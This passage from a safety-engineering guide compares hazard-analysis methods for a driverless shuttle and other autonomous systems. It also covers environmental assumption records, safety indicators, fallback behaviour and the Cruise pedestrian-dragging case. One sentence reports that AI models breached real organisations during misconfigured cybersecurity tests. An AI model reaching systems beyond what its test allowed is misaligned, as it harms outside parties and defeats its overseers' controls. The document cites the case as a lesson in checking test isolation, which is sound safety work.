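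The two methods found mostly similar scenarios. Many of the hazards involved a command that came late or in the wrong order, and both methods cover timing. HAZOP lets a team add its own guide words, which could have given it an advantage in analysing autonomous systems, but the researchers did not identify any that helped.

The differences that Heikkilä and colleagues do report come from the methods' assumptions. HAZOP does not help when the design intent itself is dangerous, and analysts using it may overlook whether a machine carried out a command. STPA requires a context for every scenario, which brings in environmental conditions that HAZOP does not emphasise. This would explain why only the STPA found the problem with braking on mud in the shuttle example.

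These conclusions rest on the analysts' experience of using the methods, not on a count of scenarios. The teams exchanged some ideas at the beginning, which may have made their results more similar. Only one member of the STPA team had used STPA before, whereas both HAZOP analysts had years of practice with HAZOP.

Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, recorded hours. Their case was Revolt, a three-metre model of a concept ship, which at that stage still depended on a remote operator. They tried three methods in turn, each of which covers both accidents and cyberattacks:

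- FMVEA, which examines how each component could fail or come under attack, mostly found single failures, such as a lost communication link.
- STPA with a security extension found more hazards in the interactions between components or people. For example, an operator could set a route and launch position when the dock had not given permission because other ships were leaving.
- CHASSIS, which applies HAZOP guide words to diagrams of how people use the system, found hazards in the order of operations, such as an operator starting work before completing the safety procedures.

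The STPA team spent 7 hours defining losses, 5 on hazards and constraints, and 30 drawing the control structure. The first two activities in CHASSIS, listing the functions and drawing the use diagram, took 13 hours. Torkildson and colleagues caution against comparing the methods directly on effort because each starts from different inputs. The order of the analyses also matters, because analysts know a boat better the second time they analyse it.

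### What the counts measure

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of which method led to which result. It analyses MammoBot, a prototype two-armed robot that supports patients who cannot hold the positions required for a breast X-ray on their own. Alongside STPA, the study used SHARD, the software adaptation of HAZOP, in a version that replaces the guide words "coarse" and "subtle" with "value".

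The findings led to 8 new requirements and tighter versions of 19 existing ones. Of these 27 requirements, 13 trace back to SHARD alone, 7 to STPA alone and 7 to both. For example, SHARD led to a rule that the robot must move to a low-force posture after a fault. STPA led to a rule that patients must confirm they have understood critical instructions. Both methods supported locking the X-ray until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, and the patient and radiographer have agreed.

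Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that the combination revealed hazards that either technique alone would probably have missed. The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the team applied STPA only to actions by the radiographer and the patient and deliberately left technical faults to SHARD. A full STPA would also have examined the robot's own commands and might have produced many of the 13 requirements credited to SHARD. The division of work is sensible, but the study cannot show what each method would find on its own.

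Both analyses also used the same eight-stage diagram of the procedure, so both could miss an event that affects the room but isn't in the diagram, such as a fire alarm during an exposure.

Counting requirements causes problems even without such a division. In *Comprehensive Concept-Phase System Safety Analysis for Hybrid-Electric Vehicles Utilizing Automated Driving Functions*, Knopf (2019) analysed a car built by university students. He used STPA and an analysis of component failures on its lane-keeping system and obtained 189 requirements, but used the failure analysis alone on its adaptive cruise control and obtained 86. He takes the difference as a sign of STPA's value and suggests applying STPA to the cruise control too.

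The suggestion is reasonable, but the comparison involves two different systems, and two methods would normally produce more requirements than one. Knopf often writes a requirement by rewording a preventive measure, so an analyst who splits one measure into three gets three requirements. He also warns that different analysts will divide a system into different control functions, which changes the number of requirements too.

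None of these studies includes FRAM. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied all four to an automatic emergency braking system. They evaluated the methods with the *unified theory of acceptance and use of technology*, a model of why people adopt a tool, based on factors such as how useful they expect it to be and how much effort they think it will take. Acceptance matters because engineers may abandon a method they dislike. But a high acceptance score does not measure hazards found, and a team could like a familiar, quick method that missed the flooded underpass.

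The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that findings from guide words and STPA overlap heavily on timing and differ on interactions and context. It does not show that any one method is best. For FRAM, a team has to rely on the reasoning behind the method and on case studies.

### How much depends on the analysts

Differences between teams may matter as much as differences between methods. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* with twelve automotive safety practitioners from Europe and North America. The vehicle was a driverless pod, similar to the shuttle, with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or safety driver.

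Three groups of four rated the same two events in four 25-minute rounds. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). The three ratings together determine an integrity level, which ranges from QM (only ordinary quality management required) through A, B and C to D, the strictest. Before round 3, the organisers gave the groups rules for rating severity and controllability. They reshuffled the groups after rounds 1 and 3 but kept the same moderators.

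| Round | Shared rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

The rules did not produce agreement when the groups first used them. In round 4, all three groups reached the same overall result for one event, but their individual ratings differed. Two groups rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2, and differences in the other ratings cancelled this out. By then everyone had discussed the same events three times, so practice may account for some of the agreement.

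Khastgir and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to gaps in the rules. To fit the workshop, they had shortened the rules and removed factors such as the type of collision, and the experts filled the gaps with their own assumptions. The organisers had also written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest rating, but for the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, exposure varied more than the other two ratings.

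Three groups could have agreed on a rating and still been wrong, because the rules themselves may be flawed. For a pod that can brake hard but is less than 6 metres and less than a second from an obstacle, the rules make the event harder to control below 11 km/h than between 11 and 16 km/h, which seems backwards. Khastgir and colleagues had asked participants not to question the rules and left checking their validity to later work.

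The organisers supplied the hazards, so the experiment did not measure how much teams differ in finding them. Teams could well differ more in finding hazards than in rating them, because a team that starts with a blank worksheet has more choices to make than one that picks a rating from a short scale.

A shuttle team can reduce this problem by having two groups rate the most serious findings separately. At the workshop's pace, ten findings would take each group about two hours. Where the ratings differ, the groups should compare the assumptions behind them before looking for a compromise. One group may have imagined the dark junction at midnight and the other at five o'clock on a winter afternoon, when the street is full of schoolchildren.

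### Help from a language model

A language model can draft unsafe control actions or guide-word deviations much faster than a team can discuss them. A wrong suggestion takes up a minute or two of a reviewer's time. An omission is more serious because nobody notices it, and a tired team can come to believe that a long, fluent list is complete.

The team can measure both kinds of error on its own system. Suppose it gives a model the shuttle's design domain and control structure, withholds its own findings, and asks for hazardous scenarios in a power cut. The model returns 80. Two reviewers, one from the control room, spend two minutes on each scenario and reject 48 as impossible, harmless or repeated. The error rate is 60%, but the review takes less than three hours.

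The reviewers then compare the list with ten findings the team had already made. If the model produced seven of them, it missed 30%, but with only ten findings to check, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. The result is also little evidence about hazards that the team itself has missed. A second run of the same model is a poor substitute for a second team because both runs may omit the same things.

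These figures are invented, but the test takes little enough effort that the team can run it before relying on any model. The team should write its own list first and use the model only to add to it. People who know the town and the vehicle should review every addition. The team should not use the model to delete scenarios or settle severity ratings, because either step can remove a hazard from the analysis before anyone has examined it.

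### Choosing a starting point

The best method to start with depends mainly on what the team knows. The times below are rough estimates for the shuttle, assuming five minutes per question, a control structure that takes as long to draw as the model boat's, and the three groups of excursions used earlier.

| Stage and available information | Start with | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept: a draft design domain and a list of functions | HAZOP on the domain limits | Leader, recorder and about four people who know the vehicle and the town | 11 hours of meetings |
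| Early design: the team knows who commands what, and the software can still change | STPA | Two or three analysts, with operators to check their work | About 55 hours for one controller |
| Detailed design: the developer has chosen the sensors | HAZOP on what each sensor reports | Perception engineer, maintenance engineer, leader and recorder | About an hour for each type of reading |
| Trial or live service: several people and vehicles depend on one another | FRAM on one scenario | Two analysts, and the people who do the work | Several days, mostly interviews |

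STPA can also start at the concept stage. Torkildson and colleagues found that designers don't need to have decided what the system will measure, because the analysis identifies what feedback the controllers need. This is a good reason to run it before ordering sensors. If the shuttle's developer had done so, it might have budgeted for a depth gauge.

An analyst who has to work alone should usually choose STPA, because its fixed wording makes gaps easier to see and HAZOP depends on a mixed team. The analyst should still ask a dispatcher and a drainage engineer to spend an afternoon looking for missing contexts.

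If a team has only two days, a HAZOP on the domain limits is probably the best use of them, because it needs little preparation and tests those limits directly. FRAM is worth the interviews it requires when people share a scarce resource, such as one assistant for ten shuttles. It would add much less for a single robot in a locked warehouse with no remote staff.

### Two combinations

When the main concern is one vehicle's decisions, the team can use HAZOP first to supply the contexts that STPA needs, and later to test the remedies.

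1. **Apply the guide words to the domain limits.** With 12 attributes and 11 guide words, there are 132 cells, or 11 hours of meetings. The team should keep all eleven words, including "after".
2. **Run the STPA with the dangerous deviations as contexts.** "Water remains after the rain has stopped" becomes the context of UCA-10, in which the shuttle sets off towards the flooded underpass. The resulting constraint keeps the shuttle out unless it has a recent measurement of 5 cm or less.
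3. **Apply the guide words to whatever the constraint adds.** Here that is a depth gauge. "No" reading closes the route, which is inconvenient but safe. "Less" is dangerous. If a plastic bag jams the float at 2 cm, the gauge sends a fresh reading every minute, the constraint holds, and the shuttle drives into 30 cm of water.

The jammed gauge is a new finding that arose from the remedy for an earlier one. A second gauge of a different type would expose the fault, and the shuttle would have to stay out whenever the two disagreed. The analysts could also start with STPA, but they would then have to think of the water themselves.

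For a service that depends on several people, FRAM should come first. It shows which commands people will need under pressure, and some of those commands may be missing from the control structure.

1. **Build a FRAM model of one scenario,** using interviews with the people who do the work. For the power cut, this reveals the queue and the temptation for the assistant to hurry.
2. **Calculate the coupling that matters most.** For the power cut, the queue calculation pointed to parking half the shuttles.
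3. **Add the new command to the control structure and run the STPA on it.** The dispatcher can now order shuttles to park, a command that the original structure did not contain.

The analyst can then use the four types of unsafe control action to identify problems that the queue calculation could not reveal. The dispatcher might not give the order while shuttles are filling the junctions, or might give it only after they have blocked one another in. She might also cancel it too soon, when the signals have come back on in one street but not in the next.

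Giving the order can also be dangerous. The same power cut may have stopped the drainage pump, so the underpass may be flooded, and a shuttle may have to cross it to reach the nearest parking bay. The dispatcher therefore needs a list of bays that shuttles can reach without crossing a low point, either on paper or on a computer with its own battery.

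## Recording and bounding assumptions about the environment

The dispatcher's list of parking bays is reliable only if its author knew every low point in the town and no diversion has since sent traffic through one. Every finding about conditions outside the design domain depends on assumptions like these. Inside the domain, the developer can drive the shuttle through 8 mm/h of rain and see what happens. For a flooded underpass or a blackout, the team relies on interviews, records and imagination, and any mistake carries over into every finding based on them.

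### Where the assumptions sit in each method

None of the shuttle's worksheets has a column for assumptions, so the team has to know where to look for them.

Assumptions about the environment enter STPA partly through its definition of a hazard, which includes a worst-case environment. Analysts have to decide how bad the worst case is, and the shuttle's team chose 30 cm of still water. In 60 cm the shuttle might float, and none of the unsafe control actions covers that possibility.

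Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives an example of engineers openly stating such a choice. One requirement for TCAS II, which warns airliner pilots of possible mid-air collisions, covers traffic of up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The engineers recorded the assumption that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Because the assumption includes dates, later readers can tell when to check it again.

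STPA's process models also contain assumptions. Before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, the operators thought the liquid in one unit was below its threshold. Leveson notes that the tank had no sensors above its maximum fill level. An instrument that covers only the expected range cannot show that a value has gone beyond it. If the shuttle's developer bought a depth gauge that only measured up to 5 cm, it would read 5 cm in a flood, and the constraint of "5 cm or less" would allow the shuttle to enter the water.

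In HAZOP, the assumptions are mostly in the design intent. Row 2 of the shuttle's worksheet gives the intent as "water clears as the rain stops", which is an assumption about the town's drains. The safeguards column also contains assumptions. For example, it lists a remote assistant who can help "if the network holds".

In FRAM, the assumptions are in the background functions. In the model of the power cut, the police need officers and the shuttles need battery charge, but no function supplies either. The team has therefore assumed that both will be available, even though people across the town will be calling the police and the shuttles will stand for hours with their lights and heating on.

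To collect these beliefs, the team can ask what would have to be true of the town for each finding to hold. The same question applies to cases the team deleted, because a deletion is also a finding. Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues wrote down three assumptions before their STPA of the mine: drivers stay in their machines, anyone working outside a machine stays in a guarded area, and drivers have enough training in rules such as those on speed and distance. The third is the easiest to forget, since it can become false when one experienced driver leaves.

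### The assumption record

For each warning sign a team plans to watch, Leveson asks them to record the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check that assumption, and what to do if it fails. An *assumption record* also lists the assumption's source, the findings that depend on it, the plausible ways it could fail, and its owner. The table contains three of these records for the shuttle.

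| Field | R-1: Rain and water | R-2: Network in a power cut | R-3: Routes to parking bays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | When the rain sensor reads zero, no water on the route is deeper than 5 cm ("no rain means no standing water") | The mobile network delivers live pictures for at least two hours after the power fails | A shuttle can reach every bay on the dispatcher's list without crossing a low point |
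| Source | Experience on test days; nobody wrote it down | Letter from the network operator | Town survey map, checked by a bus driver |
| Dependent findings | The monitor's "inside" verdict; the lock on autonomous driving | The assistant's approvals; the second assistant on call | Parking half the fleet during a power cut |
| Plausible ways to fail | Blocked drain; burst main; pump without power; storm that outpaces the drains | Worn batteries; too many callers; a mast taken out of use | Diversion through the underpass; subsidence; a bay added without a survey |
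| Indicator and timing | More than 3 cm of water with the sensor at zero; staff measure after every storm | Pictures over a second late, checked continuously; annual battery test overdue | Notice of road works on an approach, checked weekly |
| Owner | Safety engineer | Control room manager | Dispatcher |
| Response | Close the underpass until someone has measured the depth | Start parking shuttles at once | Take the bay off the list |

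R-1 is already false, as excursion A shows. The team should mark it as false and keep it, because its list of dependent findings shows what needs repair. A replacement might read "the depth gauge is accurate to within 1 cm". This assumption can also be false, as the jammed float showed, but it is much easier to check because a technician can hold a ruler next to the gauge.

A good statement of an assumption includes a quantity or an event that would prove it wrong. "Drainage on the route is adequate" would be useless because people could keep believing it no matter how often the route flooded.

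For the "plausible ways to fail", Leveson asks only whether an assumption could fail during the life of the system. She calls this its *vulnerability* and recommends using it instead of a probability because teams often dismiss real hazards as too unlikely. For the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, the assumed rate was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events that early would have been about 1 in 74,000, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

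A yes-or-no test may exclude very little, because almost anything is possible. Leveson sets aside events such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, and accepts that one could call plausibility a stand-in for likelihood. She ranks the remaining assumptions by the severity of the hazards they lead to. The shuttle's three hazards do not differ in severity, so its team could start with the records that the most findings depend on.

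### Three regions

The records let analysts state which conditions the analysis covers. They divide the conditions the shuttle may meet into three regions, which the table shows for water in the underpass.

| Region | Example | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | Up to 5 cm | The risk is acceptable, on the test evidence and the recorded assumptions |
| Outside but analysed | 30 cm of still water | The team has identified specific hazardous scenarios and a response to each, which hold while the assumptions do |
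| Outside and unanalysed | Flowing water, or 60 cm | Nothing about the level of risk |

The domain limits mark the edge of the first region. A sensing margin makes the shuttle act before it reaches that edge, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as working to a smaller domain. If the shuttle stops for water deeper than 3 cm, it no longer drives through water between 3 and 5 cm deep, but those depths are still inside the domain and the developer's claim still covers them.

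A *reduced operating domain* is a narrower set of limits that applies after something has changed. Osborne and Hawkins build on a proposal by Colwell and others, who restricted the domain after faults in the vehicle. They add changes in the surroundings, alone or in combination with faults. Suppose that the street lighting fails and the shuttle's cameras can detect a pedestrian only 12 m away. With the two-second delay and gentle braking assumed earlier, the highest speed from which it can stop in that distance satisfies

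2*v* + *v*² / 4 = 12

which gives *v* = 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. A limit of 10 km/h would leave 4.5 m to spare. Until the developer has tested the shuttle at that speed on unlit streets, driving there is an analysed excursion. Once the tests support the limit, "unlit, at up to 10 km/h" can join the first region.

The edge of the second region is harder to mark because it depends on what the team considered. The region can also have gaps, since an analysis of 30 cm of water doesn't automatically cover 15 cm, where the shuttle may get through and carry silt away in its brakes. The shuttle may not be able to detect the edge either, because still and slowly flowing water may look alike to its cameras. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks who or what handles a departure from the specified operating environment. In the third region, a response designed for the particular condition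 can't do so, because nobody has considered that condition.

What the developer can do about the third region is describe its nearest parts. Under SACE, the report on operation outside the domain must give the hazardous scenarios, the details of the analysis and its limitations, and Hawkins and colleagues name assumptions about the outside environment as one kind of limitation. For the shuttle, that part of the report might read:

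> The analysis covers still water 30 cm deep in the underpass, and a power cut of up to two hours after dark. It does not cover other depths above 5 cm, flowing water, floating objects, or flooding elsewhere on the route. The findings on the power cut depend on R-2 and R-3.

Leveson's TCAS documents link limitations to assumptions in the same way. One environmental assumption is that all aircraft have working transponders, the radio devices that report their position, so the matching limitation is that TCAS provides no protection against an aircraft without a working one. An airline or regulator can act on that limitation, for instance by keeping such aircraft out of the airspace.

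SACE also requires developers to document the assumptions in their approach to recognising the boundary and in their assessment of the transitions across it. The same assumption about the mobile network could therefore appear in three documents, worded differently in each. It is safer to record each assumption once in a single register and have the documents cite it by number.

The regions also change when a recorded assumption stops being true. Suppose the network operator fits smaller batteries that last 30 minutes. The rest of a two-hour power cut then falls in the unanalysed region, even though nobody has changed the shuttle, its software or its safety documents.

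### Watching for assumptions that fail

A *leading indicator* is a warning sign that appears before an accident. In Leveson's version, it signals that an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. She took the idea partly from assumption-based planning, which RAND, an American research organisation, developed mainly to help the US Army plan years ahead. Around the indicators she places four kinds of activity:

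- *Shaping actions* help to keep the assumption true. The council could clear the drains every October, before the leaves block them.
- *Hedging actions* prepare for its failure. The dispatcher could have a rule for closing the underpass and a printed list of bays.
- *Signposts* are foreseeable changes that trigger a planned review, such as a new housing estate that will drain towards the underpass.
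- *Assumption checking* looks for changes that nobody planned, as when a member of staff measures the water after a storm.

Analysts can also derive leading indicators from a FRAM model, using the method described in *Developing Leading Safety Indicators using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Finkelstein, Costantino and colleagues, 2021). For the shuttle, a good candidate is the share of underpass closures that begin with a bus driver's radio call. If that share falls from eight in ten to two in ten, the dispatcher is losing her quickest source of news and can arrange another before the next flood.

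An indicator can stop giving early warning if people loosen its threshold. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, where a toxic gas release in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history, the refrigeration that kept a chemical cool was switched off, most likely to save money. Leveson reports that the threshold for the high-temperature alarm was then raised to match, which removed the early warning. The shuttle's control room could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it raised the limit on picture delay from one second to five because the alert kept going off. The owner of R-2 should have to approve that change, and should first check which findings depend on the old limit.

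The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen illustrates another reason the owner matters. The safety of TCAS there depended on two controllers being on duty and on airlines training pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicted the controller. But the Swiss control centre had been using one controller at night for some time. The training assumption had also been false for a long time, and apparently either nobody was responsible for checking it or whoever was responsible had not done so. Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to own some checks, because project managers are under pressure to keep the service running. She also wants the response written before anyone has a reason to deny the problem.

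Tests also rest on assumptions about their environment. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had left its models able to reach real organisations. The assumption that the tests were isolated was false. The best indicator of whether such an assumption holds is one outside the test system, such as an independent log of outgoing connections.

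Some evidence suggests that this kind of programme is workable. Leveson describes a trial by Dokas and colleagues at a drinking water plant, where an extension of STPA produced 43 warning signs. Staff were already using six of them, and the plant considered 14 important enough to adopt in its safety management system. Leveson also recalls that documenting the assumptions behind TCAS did not take unreasonable effort, though she calls this anecdotal. Neither case shows that the indicators prevented an accident.

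### Performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, the standard for safety cases of driverless vehicles, addresses the same problem starting from the developer's claims. Its scope, which GlobalSpec reproduces, includes environmental changes that may affect the design domain. Its main tool for detecting them is the *safety performance indicator* (SPI).

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured value, compared with a threshold, that bears on a particular claim in the safety case. The measured depth of water in the underpass becomes an SPI when the developer sets a threshold of 3 cm and ties it to the claim that the shuttle never drives into deep water. If a reading violates the threshold, the claim is false as it stands. Koopman and Kane explain that the developer has then either missed something in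 the argument or made an assumption that is less true than it seemed.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 uses this definition and requires SPIs in the safety case (clause 16.1.1). The standard does not accept a set made up only of lagging indicators, which count incidents after they happen. It highly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with what the lagging ones later recorded, so that developers can recalibrate the indicators. Developers must also consider whether a software update calls for new SPIs.

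Ratiu and colleagues stress that a violated SPI falsifies its claim, but a claim can be false without its SPI being violated. A safety case also has too many claims for each to have an SPI. In R-1, for example, nobody had recorded the assumption that a dry sensor meant a dry road, so nobody would have thought to attach an indicator to it.

To catch such gaps, Ratiu and colleagues propose *meta-SPIs*, which monitor the indicators themselves. One of them registers any loss that occurs without a violation lower down in the safety case, so it can reveal a gap only after a loss. If the shuttle drove into a flood while every indicator was normal, the missing alarm would itself be a finding. Leveson likewise calls for investigating why the indicators gave no warning, since the reason for one omission may lead to others.

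When a violation occurs, Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering the speed, to closing part of the domain, to grounding the fleet. How quickly the operator must respond depends on fleet size and the increase in risk. The developer must also correct the analysis. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) use measurements from service to revise the risk assessment, with aircraft that taxi autonomously as their example.

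Some thresholds make sense only for a whole fleet, such as Koopman and Kane's example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. A fleet that exactly meets this budget has an 18% chance of at least one incident in its first 20 million km, so a single incident is only weak evidence that the fleet is exceeding the budget. The chance of two or more is under 2%, so a second incident should prompt the developer to reopen the claim.

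### What 10,000 quiet hours show

Suppose instead that nothing happens. The shuttles run for 10,000 hours, and no indicator for R-1's replacement shows a violation. If violations occur at a constant average rate *λ* per hour and independently of one another, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

*P* = e^(−*λT*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run this quiet would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting *P* to 0.05 gives

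*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 10,000 hours, the bound is about 0.0003 violations per hour, or one violation every 3,333 hours.

That bound is less reassuring for a larger service. A hundred shuttles running 12 hours a day accumulate 1,200 hours daily and reach 3,333 hours in under three days, so the record without violations is compatible with a violation somewhere in the fleet about twice a week. A fleet of that size runs 438,000 hours a year, and the developer would need about 1.3 million hours without a violation to bring the bound down to one a year. Koopman and Wagner make a similar point about cars in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (2020), writing that ten million test miles without a substantive incident would be a hundred times too few to prove a car as safe as a typical human driver.

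Even the modest bound of one in 3,333 hours depends on conditions that an environment can easily break.

The bound holds only if every violation would have been noticed. If the indicator catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. If nothing measures the depth of the water, no number of hours without a recorded violation gives a bound.

**The hours are independent.** Ten shuttles that pass the same underpass on the same dry afternoon provide one observation of the drains between them. For flooding, a better unit is the storm. If the quiet period included three heavy storms and the underpass stayed clear each time, the upper bound on the chance of a flood in the next storm is

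1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%

Twenty clear storms would bring the bound down to 14%, and getting it below 5% would take 59. At a dozen heavy storms a year, that is almost five years of records. The council's flood reports may go back that far, so they are more useful here than the shuttles' own logs.

**The estimate assumes that future conditions will resemble those during the recorded hours.** Ten shuttles running 12 hours a day collect 10,000 hours in 83 days. Starting in early June, they finish in late August, before the leaves fall and block the drains. Suppose the true rate is zero in summer and one violation per 500 hours in autumn. The summer figure would still be correct for summer, but in autumn the ten shuttles would meet deep water about every four days.

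The count of hours assumes that the rate stays the same. A new housing estate, a cut in the budget for clearing drains or a different route can each change the rate suddenly, and hours collected before the change then no longer apply. The developer can use the signposts in the assumption records to decide when to restart the count. A fleet of a hundred shuttles needs three years to collect 1.3 million hours, and most towns will have roadworks in that time, which can also change the rate.

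Leading indicators help because they track more common events. If water rises above 3 cm ten times as often as it rises above 5 cm, staff who track the 3 cm level will see the drains getting worse much sooner. The factor of ten is also an assumption about the underpass and needs its own record.

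## Fallback behaviour, and judging whether the analysis is good enough

A shuttle on the slope down to the flooded underpass has only seconds to respond. Developers choose its fallback behaviour in Activity 25 of the SACE guidance, using the hazardous scenarios and transitions they have already analysed. Hawkins and colleagues expect this to be a set of behaviours or principles in some cases, because the best response depends on the state of the system and its surroundings.

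### Return, stop, continue or hand over

Returning to the domain is often the safest choice if the system can undo whatever took it outside. For example, the shuttle can reverse away from the edge of the water, but it can't end a power cut, and it might have to cross several dark junctions to reach a street where the signals work.

Stopping can be dangerous, as the STPA found for a shuttle already in the water. Continuing at reduced capability, such as at walking pace, could get the shuttle out. The developer then needs evidence that the reduced mode works in conditions outside the design domain, which is hard to get. Handing over control requires a person who is free, understands the situation and has working controls.

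The shuttle needs different combinations in different places:

| Situation | First response | If that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded underpass ahead | Stop before the water | Brake as hard as possible | It can wait on dry road |
| Already in the water | Drive slowly to the nearest dry end | Open the doors and call for rescue | The water may rise |
| Dark junction ahead | Stop at a waiting place clear of traffic | Stop before the line | Help may take several minutes |
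| Halfway over a tram crossing, connection lost | Clear the tracks, then stop | Warn the tram operator and let passengers out | A tram may not be able to stop |

The choice of fallback behaviour also moves risk from one person to another. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car's occupants and other road users carry the risk, while the engineers decide whether it is acceptable. They therefore require developers to document which risks each group is willing to bear. A shuttle that stops at every dark junction protects its passengers but puts someone else at risk if it delays an ambulance, so the developer should discuss that rule with the emergency services.

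### Why the answer differs between sectors

The car, submersible and satellite in this table come from Hawkins and colleagues. The other rows apply the same reasoning to further cases.

| System and excursion | First response | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Car in extreme weather | Slow down and stop clear of traffic | It cannot change the weather, and other vehicles may hit it |
| Fixed-wing aircraft in wind above its limit | Keep flying and divert | It has to keep moving to stay in the air |
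| Ship in a channel that is too narrow | Slow down, keep enough speed to steer, and call the crew | A ship that stops can drift aground |
| Submersible below its permitted depth | Rise to a permitted depth | It must not come up under another vessel |
| Satellite out of contact with the ground | Turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the ground and wait for commands | Nobody can take over until contact returns |
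| Insulin pump with unreliable glucose readings | Return to a preset rate and alert the patient | Both stopping and continuing the last dose can cause harm |

The choice of fallback depends largely on whether the system can safely do nothing, and for how long. A satellite with enough power can wait for hours. A medical pump that stops may harm its user within a day, but medical software that looks for tumours in scans can withhold a result and leave the image to a radiologist.

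### How long a person needs to take over

Hawkins and colleagues, citing two simulator studies, write that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car after taking control. Similarly, Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their lane position. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues tested warnings given 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle. Drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally drove worse.

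*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of just under 3 seconds. That average covers the driver's first response, such as braking or turning the wheel, whereas Merat and colleagues measured how long it took to drive steadily again. A developer who used the 3-second figure as the time to regain full control would greatly underestimate how long drivers need.

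At 30 km/h the shuttle covers 292 metres in 35 seconds. Its remote assistant may need more or less time than a driver in a simulator, but she also has to identify the street from images that may be delayed. The shuttle should therefore, if it can, stop somewhere safe before it hands over to her.

Hawkins and colleagues list several other problems with handovers. People are poor at monitoring a system that rarely needs them, and they lose their skills without practice. Handovers also tend to happen in difficult conditions. A person may also override a safe action. If the shuttle reverses away from a flood that looks like wet road on the assistant's screen, she might order it forward. It can also be unclear who has control, so the shuttle should keep control of its brakes until she has explicitly accepted it.

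### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A fallback that begins outside the design domain also runs there, at least at first, and can itself be dangerous. In the best-documented case of a harmful fallback, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. The taxi was on the kind of city street it served every day, so it had probably not left its domain. But the developer's assumption that pulling over would reduce the risk could fail in the same way outside the domain.

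Cruise (2024) released the investigation, including a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. A human driver in the next lane struck the woman and threw her in front of the taxi, which hit her at about 30 km/h. The taxi's software then had to infer the point of impact from the tracked positions of objects just before it. The relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the tracking data did not reflect her true position, so the software inferred that she had been at the side of the car.

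A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software selected a stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position. The taxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again, reached 12 km/h and dragged the woman about 6 metres. It stopped only because her body resisted its movement and the wheels turned at different speeds, which the software treated as a loss of driving capability.

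Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a search for broken parts would have missed the problem. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that remote staff connected only when the taxi was already pulling over, and that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. He also objects to the industry term "minimal risk condition" for the state the taxi was trying to reach. The term means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but there may be safer options.

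The useful analysis question is "When would pulling over be dangerous?" In STPA, one answer is an unsafe control action:

> The driving function gives "pull over" when a person is under the vehicle.

An analyst can write this without imagining the other car. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used terms like "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked the pedestrian in this crash. The exact sequence was unusual, but any taxi company in a city has to plan for hitting a pedestrian, who can end up under the car.

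Working back from that command, the analyst would ask why the software might classify the way as clear. HAZOP offers another route, because applying the guide word "other than" to the location of an impact gives the case of a frontal collision recorded as a side collision. In FRAM, "nobody under the vehicle" would be a precondition for pulling over, and the team would find that no function reliably supplied it. These questions are easier to ask after the accident, and a team that had asked them beforehand might not have acted on the answers.

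The better default after hitting a person is to stay still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. Cruise recalled the software on 7 November 2023. According to NHTSA, the company said the defect was that a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary.

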